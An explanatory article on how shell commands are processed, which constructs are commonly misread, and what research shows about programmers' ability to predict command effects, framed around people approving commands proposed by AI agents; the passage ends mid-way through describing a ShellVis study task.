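# How accurately programmers read shell commands, and what that means for approving commands written by AI agents

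## How a shell turns a typed line into actions

A shell is a program that reads commands, either typed or saved in a file (a script), and starts other programs. Bash is the most common shell on Linux. People use shells to move and delete files, install software and manage distant machines, often with a one-liner, a whole task written on a single line. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands or calling tools, also write one-liners, and the person in charge of an agent often has to allow or refuse a line before it runs. The protection this gives depends partly on how well the person can tell from the text what the line will do.

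Reading a shell command accurately is harder than it looks because the shell first rewrites the typed line in several passes, and the programs it runs receive only the result.

### The order of processing

The Open Group (2024) publishes the current edition of POSIX, the standard that most Unix shells follow more or less closely, and the standard fixes the order of the passes. GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page from the manual of Bash, lists nearly the same seven steps. (GNU is the free-software project behind Bash and many of the standard Linux tools.) One short line is enough to show most of them at work:

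`grep -l "$word" *.txt | xargs rm`

Someone might type this command to delete every text file that mentions a certain phrase. The program `grep` searches files for a pattern. With the option `-l`, it prints the names of the matching files instead of the matching lines, according to GNU's *General Output Control*. `rm` deletes the files whose names it receives. `xargs`, which sits between them in the command, reads text and turns it into arguments, the separate pieces of text that a program receives when it starts. In this example, the directory holds two text files, `budget.txt` and `old notes.txt`, the variable `word` has the value `due date`, and only `old notes.txt` contains this phrase.

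The shell first splits the line into tokens at blanks and at operators such as `|`. It must recognise quotation marks at this stage, because a blank inside quotes does not end a token. This produces six words and one operator. The shell has not replaced anything yet, so the dollar sign, asterisk and quotation marks are still in place. It then parses the tokens into two simple commands joined by a pipe.

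The shell next performs variable expansion, replacing each variable's name with its current value. Single quotes turn off the special meaning of everything between them, so `grep` would receive `'$word'` as the literal text `$word`. Double quotes still allow expansion, so `"$word"` becomes `due date`. In the same pass, the shell performs command substitution, which runs any command inside `$(...)` and replaces it with its output, even within double quotes. In `echo "Done: $(rm budget.txt)"`, the shell therefore deletes `budget.txt` before it runs `echo`, which only prints text.

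The shell then performs word splitting, which cuts the results of expansions outside double quotes at spaces, tabs and newlines. Greenberg and Blatt (2019) give an example in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*. In a directory with files `a`, `b` and `c`, and with `x` set to `a b`, `ls $x` lists two files, while `ls "$x"` fails because no file is named `a b`. In the `grep` line, the quotation marks keep `due date` together. Without them, `grep` would search for `due` and treat `date` as the name of a file to search.

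After splitting, the shell expands file patterns, a step called globbing. It replaces `*.txt` with the names of the matching files in the directory, here `budget.txt` and `old notes.txt`. Because splitting is already finished, the space in the second name does not divide it, and `grep` receives that name as a single argument. The shell then removes the quotation marks that were in the typed line, but keeps any that came from a variable's value as ordinary characters.

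The shell's last step before starting a program is redirection: `>` sends a command's output to a file, and `<` takes its input from one. The example has no redirections, but if `> matches.txt` came after `*.txt`, the shell would create that file, or empty an existing one, before starting `grep`. `xargs` would then receive no input, because the shell connects the pipe before it performs redirections, so the redirection would send `grep`'s output to the file instead of the pipe.

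Finally the shell starts `grep` and `xargs` with the pipe between them, so that whatever `grep` prints becomes the input of `xargs`.

### A second splitting, outside the shell

Up to this point, the line works as intended. `grep` finds the phrase in `old notes.txt` and writes that name into the pipe, followed by a newline. But a pipe carries only a stream of characters, with no mark to show where one argument ends, so `xargs` has to split the stream into arguments again. *xargs(1p)*, the POSIX manual page, specifies that blanks as well as newlines separate arguments unless quotation marks or backslashes in the input protect them, and `grep` wrote the name without either.

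| Program | Arguments it receives |
|---|---|
| `grep` | `-l`, `due date`, `budget.txt`, `old notes.txt` |
| `xargs` | `rm` |
| `rm` | `old`, `notes.txt` |

`rm` tries to delete two files, `old` and `notes.txt`, instead of `old notes.txt`, the file that `grep` found. If neither exists, `rm` prints two error messages and deletes nothing. Worse, if the directory contains a separate `notes.txt`, `rm` deletes it even though `grep` found no match in it.

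Adding quotation marks to the typed line would not stop `xargs` from splitting names at blanks and newlines, because the shell removes the marks before `xargs` starts. The usual remedy is the `-0` option. GNU's *Security Considerations for xargs* explains that this option makes `xargs` separate names at the NUL character instead. The program that sends the names to `xargs` must then separate them with NUL characters too.

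GNU's *Unsafe File Name Handling* says the problem is infrequent, since most file names contain no blanks, but gives an extreme case. An administrator schedules a daily job that finds old files whose names begin with `#` and pipes the list to `xargs rm`. Any user of that machine can then delete any file on it, by creating files and directories whose names `xargs` will split so that one piece is the path of the target file. Someone who reads the job as "delete old files that begin with #" will be right on most days, which makes the mistake difficult to notice.

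### What accurate reading consists of

To read a line accurately is to answer three questions about it correctly before it runs:

- Which commands run, and under what conditions?
- Which exact arguments does each program receive?
- Which files or systems change?

Reading accuracy is how often a person gets these answers right. Some of them are much easier to work out from the text of the line than others.

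The typed line largely determines which commands run, because its operators are visible and their rules do not depend on the current directory or on variables. A pipe starts the programs on both sides. After `&&`, the next command runs only if the previous one returned an exit status of zero, which by convention means success. After `||`, it runs only if the status was not zero, and after `;` it runs in either case. In `cd build && rm *.o`, a reader can see that `rm` runs only if the change of directory succeeds. The reader can also work out that `*.o` refers to files in `build`, because the shell does not expand it until it is about to run `rm`.

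A user can define an alias or a function named `grep`, and the shell will run that instead of the program. The shell treats `rm` in the example as an argument to `xargs`, not as a command, so a person has to know `xargs` to see that the line can delete files. GNU `xargs` runs its command at least once, according to its manual page, *xargs(1)*, so `rm` starts even when `grep` finds nothing, then reports an error because it has no file names.

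A reader can tell from a command's text where the number of arguments can vary. According to GNU's *Shell Expansions*, only word splitting, globbing and brace expansion (a Bash addition that turns `{a,b}.txt` into `a.txt b.txt`) can turn one word into several in Bash, apart from a few special variables and arrays. So `"$word"` will be exactly one argument whatever its value, and `*.txt` may be any number of them. But the arguments themselves depend on the variables' values and the directory's contents, which the line doesn't show.

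An empty variable can change which files the command deletes. Suppose that `word` has no value, perhaps because an earlier command failed to set it. GNU documents that Bash drops an empty variable if it is unquoted but passes it as an empty argument if it is quoted. Without the quotation marks, `grep` would take the next word, `budget.txt`, as the text to search for. With them, it receives an empty pattern, which matches every line, so it lists every text file that has anything in it. `rm` then deletes `budget.txt` but misses `old notes.txt` because of the space in its name. The same typed line, with the variable quoted as guides recommend, deletes nothing when `word` holds `due date`.

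Greenberg and Blatt, who built an executable formal model of the shell, describe globbing as a dynamic search on the results of earlier expansions, so no parser can determine its result in advance. They think expansion very easily produces too many or too few arguments, and they cite the famous example of the Steam script that wiped users' hard drives. Even someone who knows the POSIX standard perfectly can't read some lines correctly without knowing which shell will run them. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined" in the parts of the standard that concern the shell, and they found bugs in four shells in active use, including Bash.

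To predict which files change, a person needs to know all of this and also something about each program. The shell's rules don't cover the fact that `-l` makes `grep` print file names, that `xargs` splits at blanks, or that `rm` does not delete a directory unless an option tells it to. The effects also depend on timing. GNU warns that a list of files can go out of date after one program compiles it and before `xargs` acts on it, which an attacker can exploit. Files can also change between a person's reading of a line and its execution, and that interval is usually longer.

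### Reading, writing and approving

Researchers have rarely measured separately how well people predict what a shell command will do. Most of the evidence is about writing or approving commands.

People who write a command know what they want it to do, and they can stick to familiar constructs, try the command on a few files and correct it. Readers have to interpret whatever was written, including operators they would never have chosen. Errors in scripts are therefore only indirect evidence of how well programmers read commands. For example, a writer may leave a variable unquoted because they do not know that the shell splits unquoted values at blanks, or because they know the rule but expect no blanks, and the script alone does not show which.

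Horowitz and Heer (2026) report in *ShellVis* that they found no formal studies specifically about the challenges of shell scripts. They instead cite a 2021 panel of specialists, who blamed opaque syntax, poor visibility of the shell's state and irreversible operations. Those complaints match the three questions above fairly well, but they are expert opinion and include no error rates. In their own evaluation, Horowitz and Heer gave seven people with one to 20 years of shell experience four scripting tasks in an editor that displays each command's effects on a simulated file system. The participants found the display helpful, but they were writing scripts and could see the results as they worked, so the study does not measure how well they would have predicted those results unaided.

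An approval prompt shows a person the command that an agent proposes to run and holds the command back until the person allows or refuses it.

A person's answer to an approval prompt combines a prediction of what the command will do with a judgement about whether those effects are acceptable. The person can also skip the prediction and press the key without reading. We would expect a high approval rate both from careful readers of harmless commands and from people who have stopped looking. To measure how accurately people read commands, an experimenter would have to ask them what a command will do and compare their answers with what it does.

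Prompts of this sort are much older than AI agents. With the option `-p`, described in *xargs(1p)*, `xargs` prints each command it has constructed and waits for an affirmative answer before running it. In the example, the person would see `rm old notes.txt ?...`. By then every expansion and both rounds of splitting are over, so the prompt shows much more than the typed line did. But the space between the two arguments looks exactly like the space in the name of the file the person wants to delete, so the person can't tell from the prompt whether `rm` will receive one argument or two.

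## Constructs whose likely reading differs from what the shell does

Some commands are easy to misread because they look like they do one thing, but the shell, or the program it starts, does another. This section covers eight of them. Nobody seems to have counted how many people misread any of them. The likely readings are inferences from manuals, which warn about several of these commands, and from mailing lists and notes by people who were surprised by one. Most of those people had written the command themselves, so their accounts are evidence more about writing commands than about reading them.

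The first four commands contain a fault that a person can find in the text. The other four can work or do damage, depending on variables, files or settings that the text does not show.

### Faults that the text reveals

`find . -delete -name "*.tmp"`

`find` goes through a directory and everything beneath it, here starting from the current directory (`.`). This command tries to delete everything below the current directory, though most people would probably expect it to delete only the files whose names end in `.tmp`.

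This behavior comes from `find`, since the shell only passes on the arguments in the order the user typed them. According to the GNU manual page *find*, `find` evaluates its arguments as an expression for each file, from left to right, until the outcome is known. `-delete` is part of that expression and counts as true if the deletion succeeds. In `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"`, `find` therefore deletes each file before comparing its name with the pattern. In `find . -name "*.tmp" -delete`, the name test comes first, and `find` doesn't reach `-delete` for files that fail it.

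People have argued for years about how `find` treats the order of its arguments. In *find -delete .. Do What I Mean?*, Polzer (2007) replied to a user who said that `find` had deleted everything without warning and that argument order made no difference in any other tool they used. Polzer had some sympathy but saw no way to change the rule without breaking the traditional behaviour. In *Docs for find -delete out of sync*, admin4 (2022) bet that 90% of people would misread such a command, and suggested asking ten friends what it does without letting them try it. That would be a reasonable small test of reading accuracy, but admin4 only proposed it, so the 90% is a guess.

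Voelker (2022), a maintainer of GNU `find`, replied in the same thread that the parts of a `find` command can't be reordered like the parts of a sentence, and that the project could only warn users in the documentation. In an earlier message, signed Berny (2022), he had written that nothing surprising was going on. The rule is simple once someone has learned it, but admin4 could still be right about how people who haven't learned it will read the command.

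GNU's *Cleaning Up*, a page of the `find` manual, has a harder example:

`find dirname -path dirname/foo -prune -o -delete`

`-prune` makes `find` skip a directory's contents and `-o` means "or", so this command looks like an instruction to skip `foo` and delete the rest. But `-delete` makes `find` process each directory's contents before the directory itself, and `-prune` has no effect in that order. GNU warns that the files in `foo` will be deleted too. Recent versions of GNU `find` will not run the command unless the user also writes `-depth`, the option that sets this order. Someone who first tested the command with `-print` in place of `-delete` would see a list without `foo`, because `-print` does not change the order. GNU therefore advises adding `-depth` to such test runs.

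`make 2>&1 > out`

In `make 2>&1 > out`, the program `make`, which builds software, writes ordinary output to channel 1 (standard output) and error messages to channel 2 (standard error). A natural reading is that `2>&1` merges the errors into the output and `> out` then saves both in the file `out`. In fact, the errors still appear on the terminal.

According to GNU, Bash processes redirections from left to right, and `2>&1` makes channel 2 a copy of channel 1 as it is at that moment. Redirecting channel 1 later does not change channel 2.

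| Stage | Standard output goes to | Standard error goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Before any redirection | terminal | terminal |
| After `2>&1` | terminal | terminal |
| After `> out` | `out` | terminal |

The other order, `make > out 2>&1`, sends both standard output and standard error to the file. Wooledge's *Tell me all about 2>&1* demonstrates the difference with a function that writes one line to each channel. Redirecting the function with `>/dev/null 2>&1` discards both lines, while `2>&1 >/dev/null` leaves "This is stderr" on the screen.

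Even long-time shell users may not know that the order of redirections matters. slhck.info's *The Order of Redirections in Bash Matters* (2026) is by someone who had used Bash and zsh for more than a decade and had only just learned this. It is one person's report and doesn't show how common the gap is among experienced users.

Putting `2>&1` before `> out` can also be deliberate, as when someone wants to look at the errors separately. In `make 2>&1 > out | less`, channel 1 already goes to the pipe when `2>&1` makes channel 2 a copy of it. The errors therefore go to `less`, which displays text a page at a time, and `> out` then sends the ordinary output to the file. A reader can work out from the command where each channel goes, but needs to know what the writer wanted to judge whether the order is a mistake.

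A single space can also change what a command does. The Open Group requires a file descriptor number to come directly before the redirection operator, with no space between them, so `echo 2 > a` writes the character 2 into the file `a`, while `echo 2> a` prints an empty line on the terminal and leaves `a` empty.

`sort f > f`

`sort f > f` looks as if it sorts the lines of `f` in place, but it destroys them, because the shell empties `f` before it starts `sort`. `sort -o f f` is safe, because `sort` opens the output file itself, after reading the input. Even a misspelt command can destroy a file. If you run `sotr f > g`, Bash reports that it can't find `sotr`, but it has already emptied `g`.

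With the `noclobber` option set, Bash does not let `>` overwrite an existing regular file, so `sort` never starts and `f` keeps its contents. The command `sort "$in" > "$out"` empties its input file only if both variables name the same file, which a reader can't tell from the line alone.

`sudo echo x > /etc/app.conf`

`sudo` runs a command with another user's privileges, normally those of root, the administrator's account. The obvious reading of `sudo echo x > /etc/app.conf` is that root writes `x` into a configuration file, but `sudo` raises the privileges only of `echo`. The redirection is Bash syntax, so Bash opens the file, as lhunath explains in notes on wooledge.org. Bash is running as the ordinary user, who usually can't write to files in `/etc`, so the command usually fails before `sudo` starts. Kemp (2010), in *Easy Redirection of Sudo Output*, gets "Permission denied" in the same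 way when trying to save a list of firewall rules. The usual remedy is `echo x | sudo tee /etc/app.conf`, in which `tee` opens the file with root's privileges.

If the ordinary user can write to the file, the original command works and `sudo` was unnecessary. Whether the command works therefore depends partly on the machine, but the mistake about who opens the file is visible in the command itself. The same mistake can also expose secrets. In `sudo cat /etc/shadow > copy`, root reads the protected file of password hashes, but the ordinary user's shell creates the copy. The copy belongs to that user, and under common default permissions other users of the machine can read it.

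### Faults that depend on the machine's state

`rm -rf $dir/*`

The option `-r` makes `rm` delete directories along with their contents, and `-f` stops it from asking questions or complaining about files that don't exist. A reader will probably take the command to empty whichever directory `dir` names. If the value of `dir` is `build`, it does. (It leaves hidden files, whose names begin with a dot, because `*` does not match them.)

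If the value of `dir` is `my files`, the shell splits it at the space. The Open Group specifies that splitting affects only the part of a word that came from an expansion, so the typed `/*` stays attached to the last piece, giving `my` and `files/*`. The shell then replaces `files/*` with the matching names in the directory `files`, if there is one. `rm` deletes `my`, whether it is a file or a directory, and everything the pattern matched. The directory `my files` is untouched. If neither `my` nor `files` exists, `rm` deletes nothing, and because of `-f` it prints no error and returns an exit status of zero, so the user may well believe that the command worked. If `dir` is empty, the pattern becomes `/*`, which matches the system's top-level directories.

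Quoting only the variable, as in `rm -rf "$dir"/*`, prevents problems with spaces. Quoting the whole word, as in `"$dir/*"`, would also turn off globbing, and `rm` would look for a file actually named `*`. A knowledgeable reader notices the missing quotation marks at once, but to know what the unquoted command will do, the reader needs the values of both `dir` and `IFS`, the variable that lists the characters at which the shell splits. If a script has set `IFS` to an empty value, the shell doesn't split `my files`, and the unquoted command does what its writer wanted.

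`test -s report.txt && mv report.txt archive/ || rm report.txt`

`test -s` succeeds if a file exists and is not empty. The command has the form `a && b || c`, which many people read as "if a, then b, otherwise c". On that reading, it archives the report if the file has any content and deletes it otherwise. The command does this unless `mv`, which moves the file, fails. The shell runs what follows `||` whenever the commands before it end in failure, so `rm` also runs when `test` succeeds but `mv` fails. If there is no directory called `archive`, `mv` fails and `rm` deletes a report that the writer meant to keep.

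If the command were written with `if`, `then` and `else`, it would delete the report only when the test failed. To read the short form correctly, the reader has to know that the last command runs if either of the earlier ones fails, and then consider whether the middle one can fail. `echo` rarely fails, so the short form is mostly harmless when the middle command only prints a message. Moving a file can fail for many reasons, such as a full disk or a missing permission.

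People who know other programming languages can also misread commands in which `||` comes before `&&`. In C and many languages like it, `&&` binds more tightly than `||`. In the shell, the two have equal precedence and group from the left, as both The Open Group and GNU's *Lists of Commands* specify. The Open Group's standard gives the example `true || echo foo && echo bar`, which prints `bar`. A programmer applying C's rules would expect it to print nothing. The text of the command fully determines the result, so predicting it requires no information about the machine.

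`cd build; rm -rf *`

The likely reading is "go to `build` and delete what is in it". But the semicolon runs the second command whether or not the first succeeds, so if `build` doesn't exist, the shell reports an error and then runs `rm` in the current directory. In a project directory, that would delete the source files instead of the build products. With `&&` instead of the semicolon, `rm` would run only if the change of directory succeeded.

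A script also doesn't stop by itself when `cd` fails. The Open Group's table of errors requires a script to exit after a syntax error or an invalid expansion, but not after a failure in an ordinary command, which here includes `cd`. The option `set -e` makes the shell exit after a failed command, but Greenberg and Blatt note that the standard exempts every command in a chain of `&&` and `||` except the last. So under `set -e` the shell would stop after a failed `cd` in `cd build; rm -rf *`, but in `cd build && make; rm -rf *` it would go on to run `rm`, because the `&&`, which normally makes a command safer, exempts `cd` from the option.

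The manual for `sudo` long contained an example with the same weakness:

`sudo sh -c "cd /home ; du -s * | sort -rn > USAGE"`

An example command in the sudo manual lists the directories in `/home` by size. In *sudo issue*, blind Pete (2016) quotes the manual's explanation that the command uses a second shell to make the `cd` and the redirection work, since that shell runs as root. Caren (2007), in *sudo / su*, would have used `&&`, so that `du` runs only if `cd` works. As written, if `cd` fails, `du` measures whatever directory the user happens to be in, and root's shell overwrites any file there called `USAGE`. This is a rare record of someone catching such a fault by reading, although Caren was discussing an example at leisure and was not about to run it.

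`tar -cf - photos | gzip > photos.tar.gz && rm -rf photos`

`tar` packs the directory `photos` into a single stream, `gzip` compresses it, and `rm` deletes the originals. By default, a pipeline's exit status is that of its last command, so the `&&` checks only whether `gzip` succeeded, although it suggests that the deletion depends on both the packing and the compression. If `tar` can't read some of the photos because of a disk error, it reports failure, but `gzip` compresses whatever it received and returns zero, which indicates success. The shell then runs `rm`, which deletes the directory, including any photos missing from the archive.

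With the `pipefail` option, which is in the current POSIX standard, a pipeline returns zero only if all its commands do, so in this case `rm` would not run. A script may turn the option on in its first few lines and change how a one-liner a hundred lines later behaves. Someone who sees only the one-liner can't tell whether `pipefail` is on.

### Which of these errors closer reading could catch

In the first group, a person who knows the relevant rule can find the fault without looking anything up. Someone who doesn't know that `2>&1` makes a copy can study `make 2>&1 > out` carefully and still not discover it, because the notation gives no hint of it. slhck.info's writer had used Bash and zsh for a decade, which suggests that inattention is not the main cause of this kind of error.

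In the second group, a reader who knows the rules can find where the command might go wrong and name the fact that decides it, such as the value of `dir` or the existence of `build`. They can then check that fact or rewrite the command so that it no longer matters, but they can't tell from the text alone whether a given run will do harm. Someone who objects to every unquoted variable is applying the rule correctly but will often flag a harmless command, because most directory names contain no spaces.

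Settings such as `pipefail`, `IFS`, `noclobber` and `set -e` are especially hard for a reader because nothing in a one-liner shows that they exist. An approval prompt that displays only the command omits them, so the person approving it would have to know to ask about them.

### How difficult the rules are even for specialists

Greenberg and Blatt's formal model, Smoosh, gives some idea of how hard the shell's rules are. It is an executable semantics, a definition of what each construct does that is precise enough to run as a working shell. The command language takes up 98 pages of the 2018 edition of the standard they worked from. They found the most complicated part was the "simple command", which is a program name with its arguments, redirections and variable assignments. The standard has a twelve-point outline of how the shell performs the assignments and an eleven-point outline of how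 it determines which program or function the name refers to.

They compared Smoosh with seven existing shells, using the official POSIX test suite and tests of their own. These are the numbers of tests that failed:

| Shell | Official suite (418 tests) | Greenberg and Blatt's own suite (161 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoosh | 0 | 0 |
| Bash | 4 | 30 |
| dash | 20 | 42 |
| yash | 22 | 43 |
| ksh93 | 23 | 41 |
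| mksh | 35 | 34 |
| zsh | could not run it | 52 |
| OSH | could not run it | 77 |

The right-hand column, which shows results on Greenberg and Blatt's own tests, is weaker evidence than the official suite. They used these tests while developing Smoosh, so its perfect score is unsurprising, and they admit that a few of the tests require a particular exit status where the standard allows others. They also found ten bugs in the official suite, all since confirmed, and a typographical error in the standard itself.

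The bugs they describe in detail are mostly in rarely used features. In dash, a small shell that Debian and Ubuntu use to run system scripts, arithmetic went wrong with unset or empty variables, the `times` command reported incorrect numbers, and the shell mishandled an empty alias. In yash, a background command could still read terminal input when the shell should have prevented this, and `fg`, which brings a background job to the front, printed too much.

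So people who spent years implementing these rules, and those who wrote the official tests, got some of them wrong. This is good evidence that the full set of rules is difficult, but weak evidence of how often people misread commands, because no one in the study had to predict what a command would do. Someone writing a complete shell must implement every obscure rule in the standard, while a reader needs only the rules that a given command uses. The standard is also quite clear about truncation, the order of redirections, semicolons and the grouping of `&&` and `||`, so a vague specification can't explain why someone misreads `sort f > f`.

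The standard does leave some other constructs open, and Greenberg and Blatt give an example on which the shells disagree:

`f() { break; echo hi; }; while true; do f; break; done`

One script defines a function `f` and calls it from a loop. The function contains `break`, which normally ends a loop, but the function is defined outside the loop. Most of the shells ignore the `break` and print `hi`. Zsh and an old version of Bash that came with macOS leave the loop at once and print nothing. The standard permits both. The shells also differ over `local`, a common extension that confines a variable to one function. If a script has already marked the variable as read-only, dash stops with an error, Bash silently ignores the new definition, and zsh and mksh accept it.

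The Bash manual and the POSIX standard differ on how a shell should handle `echo x > *.log`. According to the manual, Bash expands the pattern after `>` and reports an error if it matches several files. If exactly one file matches, Bash overwrites it. POSIX forbids this expansion when a shell runs a script and makes it optional when a person is typing, so in a script, a shell that strictly follows the standard would create a file literally named `*.log`. To say which file changes, a reader would need to know the shell, its mode and the contents of the directory.

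Greenberg and Blatt also used Smoosh to build a program that displays each step of expansion and evaluation in a simulated environment. It could show `my files` splitting into two words, but not `sort f > f` emptying the file, because the simulation doesn't store file contents or carry out redirections to files. They planned to study which information best helps beginners learn the shell and avoid its pitfalls, but their paper reports no tests with users.

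## Experiments and user studies with people who know the shell

Psychologists were running experiments on Unix commands in the late 1980s, but they mostly asked people to write commands. A few later studies showed finished commands to people who know the shell, but none seems to report how often they understood them correctly.

### Writing commands whose parts depend on each other

Doane, Pellegrino and Klatzky (1990) compared three groups of Unix users in *Expertise in a Computer Operating System*. On average, the novices had used Unix for eight months, the intermediates for two years and the experts for five. Doane, Kintsch and Polson describe the writing task in more detail in *Action Planning*, a 1989 conference paper. They add that all the participants had taken a course that taught pipes and other redirection symbols and required them for homework.

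Participants read a description of a task and typed the legal Unix command that would do it with the fewest keystrokes. Some tasks needed a single command and some needed several unrelated ones. Others needed a composite command, which joins simpler commands by pipes or redirection so that each depends on another. These are examples of each kind:

| Kind | Task description |
|---|---|
| Single | Display the file names of the current directory |
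| Multiple | Display the file names of the current directory; arrange the contents of file x alphabetically on the screen; display the first ten lines of file y |
| Composite | Display the first ten alphabetically arranged file names of the current directory |

The composite example can be written as `ls | sort | head`. `ls` lists the names, `sort` puts them in order, and `head` prints the first ten lines it receives. `ls` sorts names anyway, so a user who knew that could leave out `sort`. The multiple and composite commands were equally long, so length can't explain why one kind was harder than the other.

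Only the experts could produce the composite commands. The novices and intermediates succeeded with the single and multiple commands, so they knew the parts. They had also used pipes in their homework, but they couldn't combine the parts in a new way. Doane and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because pipes and redirection are basic features of Unix. They concluded that people can use these features reliably only after extensive experience.

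In *Unix system mental models and Unix system expertise*, Doane, Pellegrino and Klatzky (1989) studied how users picture the system by asking 30 computer science and engineering students to sort Unix terms by similarity and build a graph out of them. The experts best represented the higher, more abstract levels of the system, while the novices represented the concrete levels more fully. This fits the results of the writing task, since a person may know many commands but have little idea how they connect. However, arranging terms is a very different task from working out what a particular command line does.

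The 1990 research also followed users over time. Most became more expert, learning simple commands before complex ones, but Doane and colleagues report that expertise can decline, depending on how much a person uses the system. How long ago someone first used a terminal is therefore a poor guide to their current skill.

In the part of the 1990 experiment most relevant to reading, participants with different levels of experience had to comprehend written Unix commands. The abstract doesn't report how well they did, and when Doane and her colleagues returned to the data in later papers, they dealt with the writing task. So this kind of comprehension has been measured at least once, but the published summaries don't include the scores.

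### Why the parts were hard to combine

In *Action Planning*, Doane, McNamara and colleagues (1991) tried to find out what the less experienced users were missing. They studied 22 computer science and electrical engineering students in two-hour sessions. Novices had used Unix for less than 15 months, intermediates for up to three years, and experts for more than three years.

Each student worked through 21 problems that required composite commands, with a list of the files in the directory always on the screen. After a wrong answer, the experimenter handed the student a card naming the type of error, and the computer displayed a help prompt. Each problem had nine prompts, which appeared in the same order regardless of the mistake, and earlier prompts stayed on the screen.

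One problem asked for a command to format the text in a file called `ATT2` and store the result in `ATT1`. The answer was `nroff -ms ATT2>ATT1`, in which `nroff` is an old program for formatting text. For this problem, the prompts gave the following information:

| Prompt | What the student learned | Who mainly benefited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the required command does, but not its name | – |
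| 2 | The command, `nroff -ms` | Novices and intermediates |
| 3 | That a special symbol redirects output to a file | Experts |
| 4 | The symbol, `>` | Novices and, to a lesser degree, intermediates |
| 5 and 7 | A reminder of the command and the symbol, without their order | Experts (prompt 5) |
| 6 and 8 | What order to put them in | Novices and intermediates |
| 9 | The complete answer | Anyone who had not solved it yet |

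Doane and colleagues reported results for only the first four problems, where most of the learning took place. They scored each attempt by the share of required facts it displayed. The experts scored highest, though the overall difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p < .06). There was stronger evidence that the prompts affected the three groups' scores differently (p < .01). The degrees of freedom imply that there were ten novices, eight intermediates and only four experts, so the results for experts are based on very few people.

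Doane and colleagues' explanation is that users write a composite command in two stages. They first have to remember the commands and symbols they need, and then arrange them while keeping track of what each command passes to the next. The less experienced students often failed at the second stage even when they had a list of all the elements. They also deleted and substituted many more symbols than the experts did, and these errors became much rarer once a prompt supplied the order. The researchers took this as a sign that arranging the elements overloads working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. They assumed that experts organise their knowledge in a way that reduces the load.

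Missing knowledge could explain much of the same behaviour. *Modeling user action planning* (Doane, Mannes, Kintsch and colleagues, 1992) describes UNICOM, a computer simulation of a Unix user. Deleting pieces of knowledge from the expert version reproduced the main features of novice and intermediate performance. Sohn and Doane (1997), in *Cognitive Constraints on Computer Problem-Solving Skills*, later found in another experiment on help prompts that giving novices the required knowledge was not enough, because the prompts also had to reduce the demands on working memory. Missing knowledge and limited working memory probably each explain part of the behaviour.

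The 1991 experiment can't separate them cleanly. Prompt 6 was the first to give the order, but it also told students that `nroff` outputs the formatted text and to redirect that output to `ATT1`. A student who improved after reading it may have been missing a fact about `nroff` and had no trouble with memory. By that point the student had also made six unsuccessful attempts or requests for help, and five earlier prompts were on the screen.

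The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people misunderstand pipelines because they lack facts about the commands, a short note on each command should help. If they lose track of what passes from one command to the next, they will misread long pipelines even when they know every command, and showing the intermediate results would help more.

### What these results imply about reading

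It is tempting to infer that if people with two years of experience can't write a composite command, they can't read one either. The experiments don't support that inference, partly because of the way Doane and her colleagues scored the answers. Doane, Sohn and Adams (1994), in *Learning from Instruction*, explain that the computer accepted only the command with the fewest keystrokes. For one problem it accepted

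`sort file1 | head > file2`

and rejected

`sort file1 > temp; head temp > file2`

Both put the first ten lines of the sorted file into `file2`. The rejected version is clumsier, and it leaves behind a file called `temp` or overwrites one that already exists, but most people would say it works. One of the three error cards was for commands like this, which were legal and did what the problem asked but were too long. The rule was meant to force students to use pipes and redirection where they might otherwise have used temporary files. That was sensible for studying how people learn composites, but it means some of the "errors" were working solutions.

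We also expect reading a composite to be easier than writing one. The novices and intermediates improved when a prompt told them the names of the commands, the symbols or the order, and a finished command contains all of these. We don't know how much easier reading is, because a student who typed in the complete answer from prompt 9, the last prompt, may have copied it without understanding it. In the problems that needed the most new knowledge, Doane and colleagues found that novices reached a perfect score only at that prompt.

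Seeing the command doesn't remove every difficulty, though. Compare these two lines:

`sort x | head`

`head x | sort`

`sort file | head` prints the first ten lines of the sorted file, and `head file | sort` sorts the first ten lines of the original file. Both use the same two commands, so to tell them apart a reader has to keep track of what passes through the pipe. This is easy with two commands for anyone who knows them, but it becomes harder with five or six, and neither the reader nor the writer can see the intermediate results.

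Readers also need to know which commands can take input from a pipe, since the text doesn't show this. `echo build | ls` lists the current directory, though it may look like an instruction to list the contents of `build`, because `ls` ignores what comes through the pipe. `rm` ignores it too, which is why people use `xargs` to pass it file names. Doane and colleagues tested students on four kinds of knowledge. The students scored lowest on which commands can pass on or receive redirected data, and highest on the names and syntax of commands. If readers have the same gap, they could recognise every word in a line and still be wrong about what it does. This is perhaps the experiment's most useful result for judging how people read commands, although it also comes from what students wrote.

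The problems combined ten programs with four symbols for pipes and redirection. They left out most of the difficulties from the previous section, such as unquoted variables, splitting at spaces and patterns that match unexpected files. The published examples of redirection are also simple, with nothing like `2>&1`.

*Design Issues for Graphical UNIX User Interfaces* (1990), from the same group, makes the stronger claim that people need more than five years of experience before they can even begin to compose new, complex commands fluently. The experiments don't establish such a threshold. The experts in the 1990 study averaged five years of experience, so some presumably had less, and the intermediates averaged two. The ability could have appeared at any point in between. The 1991 study counted anyone with more than three years as an expert. The participants also learned Unix in the 1980s,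 when people did most of their work on it by typing commands, so five years of experience then may well have involved more practice than five years of occasional shell use does now.

### Reading commands with the effects on display

Two tasks in Horowitz and Heer's ShellVis study started with finished code, so the study comes closer to measuring how people read code than the 1991 experiment does.

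ShellVis runs a script again each time the user saves it. The script can read the user's real files, but anything it writes goes to a separate directory. After each command, the tool scans that directory and shows which files the command added, changed or removed, next to the command's output and any changes to variables. However, the current version runs on macOS, where a script that uses absolute paths (those that start from the top of the file system) can still alter the real files. The tool also offers no protection against requests sent over a network.

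Horowitz and Heer introduced participants to the tool with a script that sorts photographs into folders by year. An early version contains `mv $f $year`, where `f` is a photograph and `year` might be `2022`. If there is a folder called `2022`, `mv` puts the photograph into it. If there isn't, `mv` renames the photograph to `2022`, and the next photograph from that year overwrites it. A reader can't tell from the line alone whether it will file the photographs or destroy most of them. The display made the mistake visible, and the fix was to add `mkdir $year` before `mv` to create the folder.

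One of the reading tasks paired a pipeline of five commands with the question "What does this script do?" The pipeline reads a system log, keeps the lines that end in "Sandbox restriction", extracts the requestor's name, sorts the names and counts how often each occurs. The counts depend on the sorting because `uniq -c`, which does the counting, only combines identical lines that are next to each other.

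The other task was about deleting the folders of users who had asked for their accounts to be removed. Their names were in a text file, and the participants received a script that, on one line, would look like this:

`cat users-to-delete.txt | while read LINE; do rm -rf "users/$LINE"; done`

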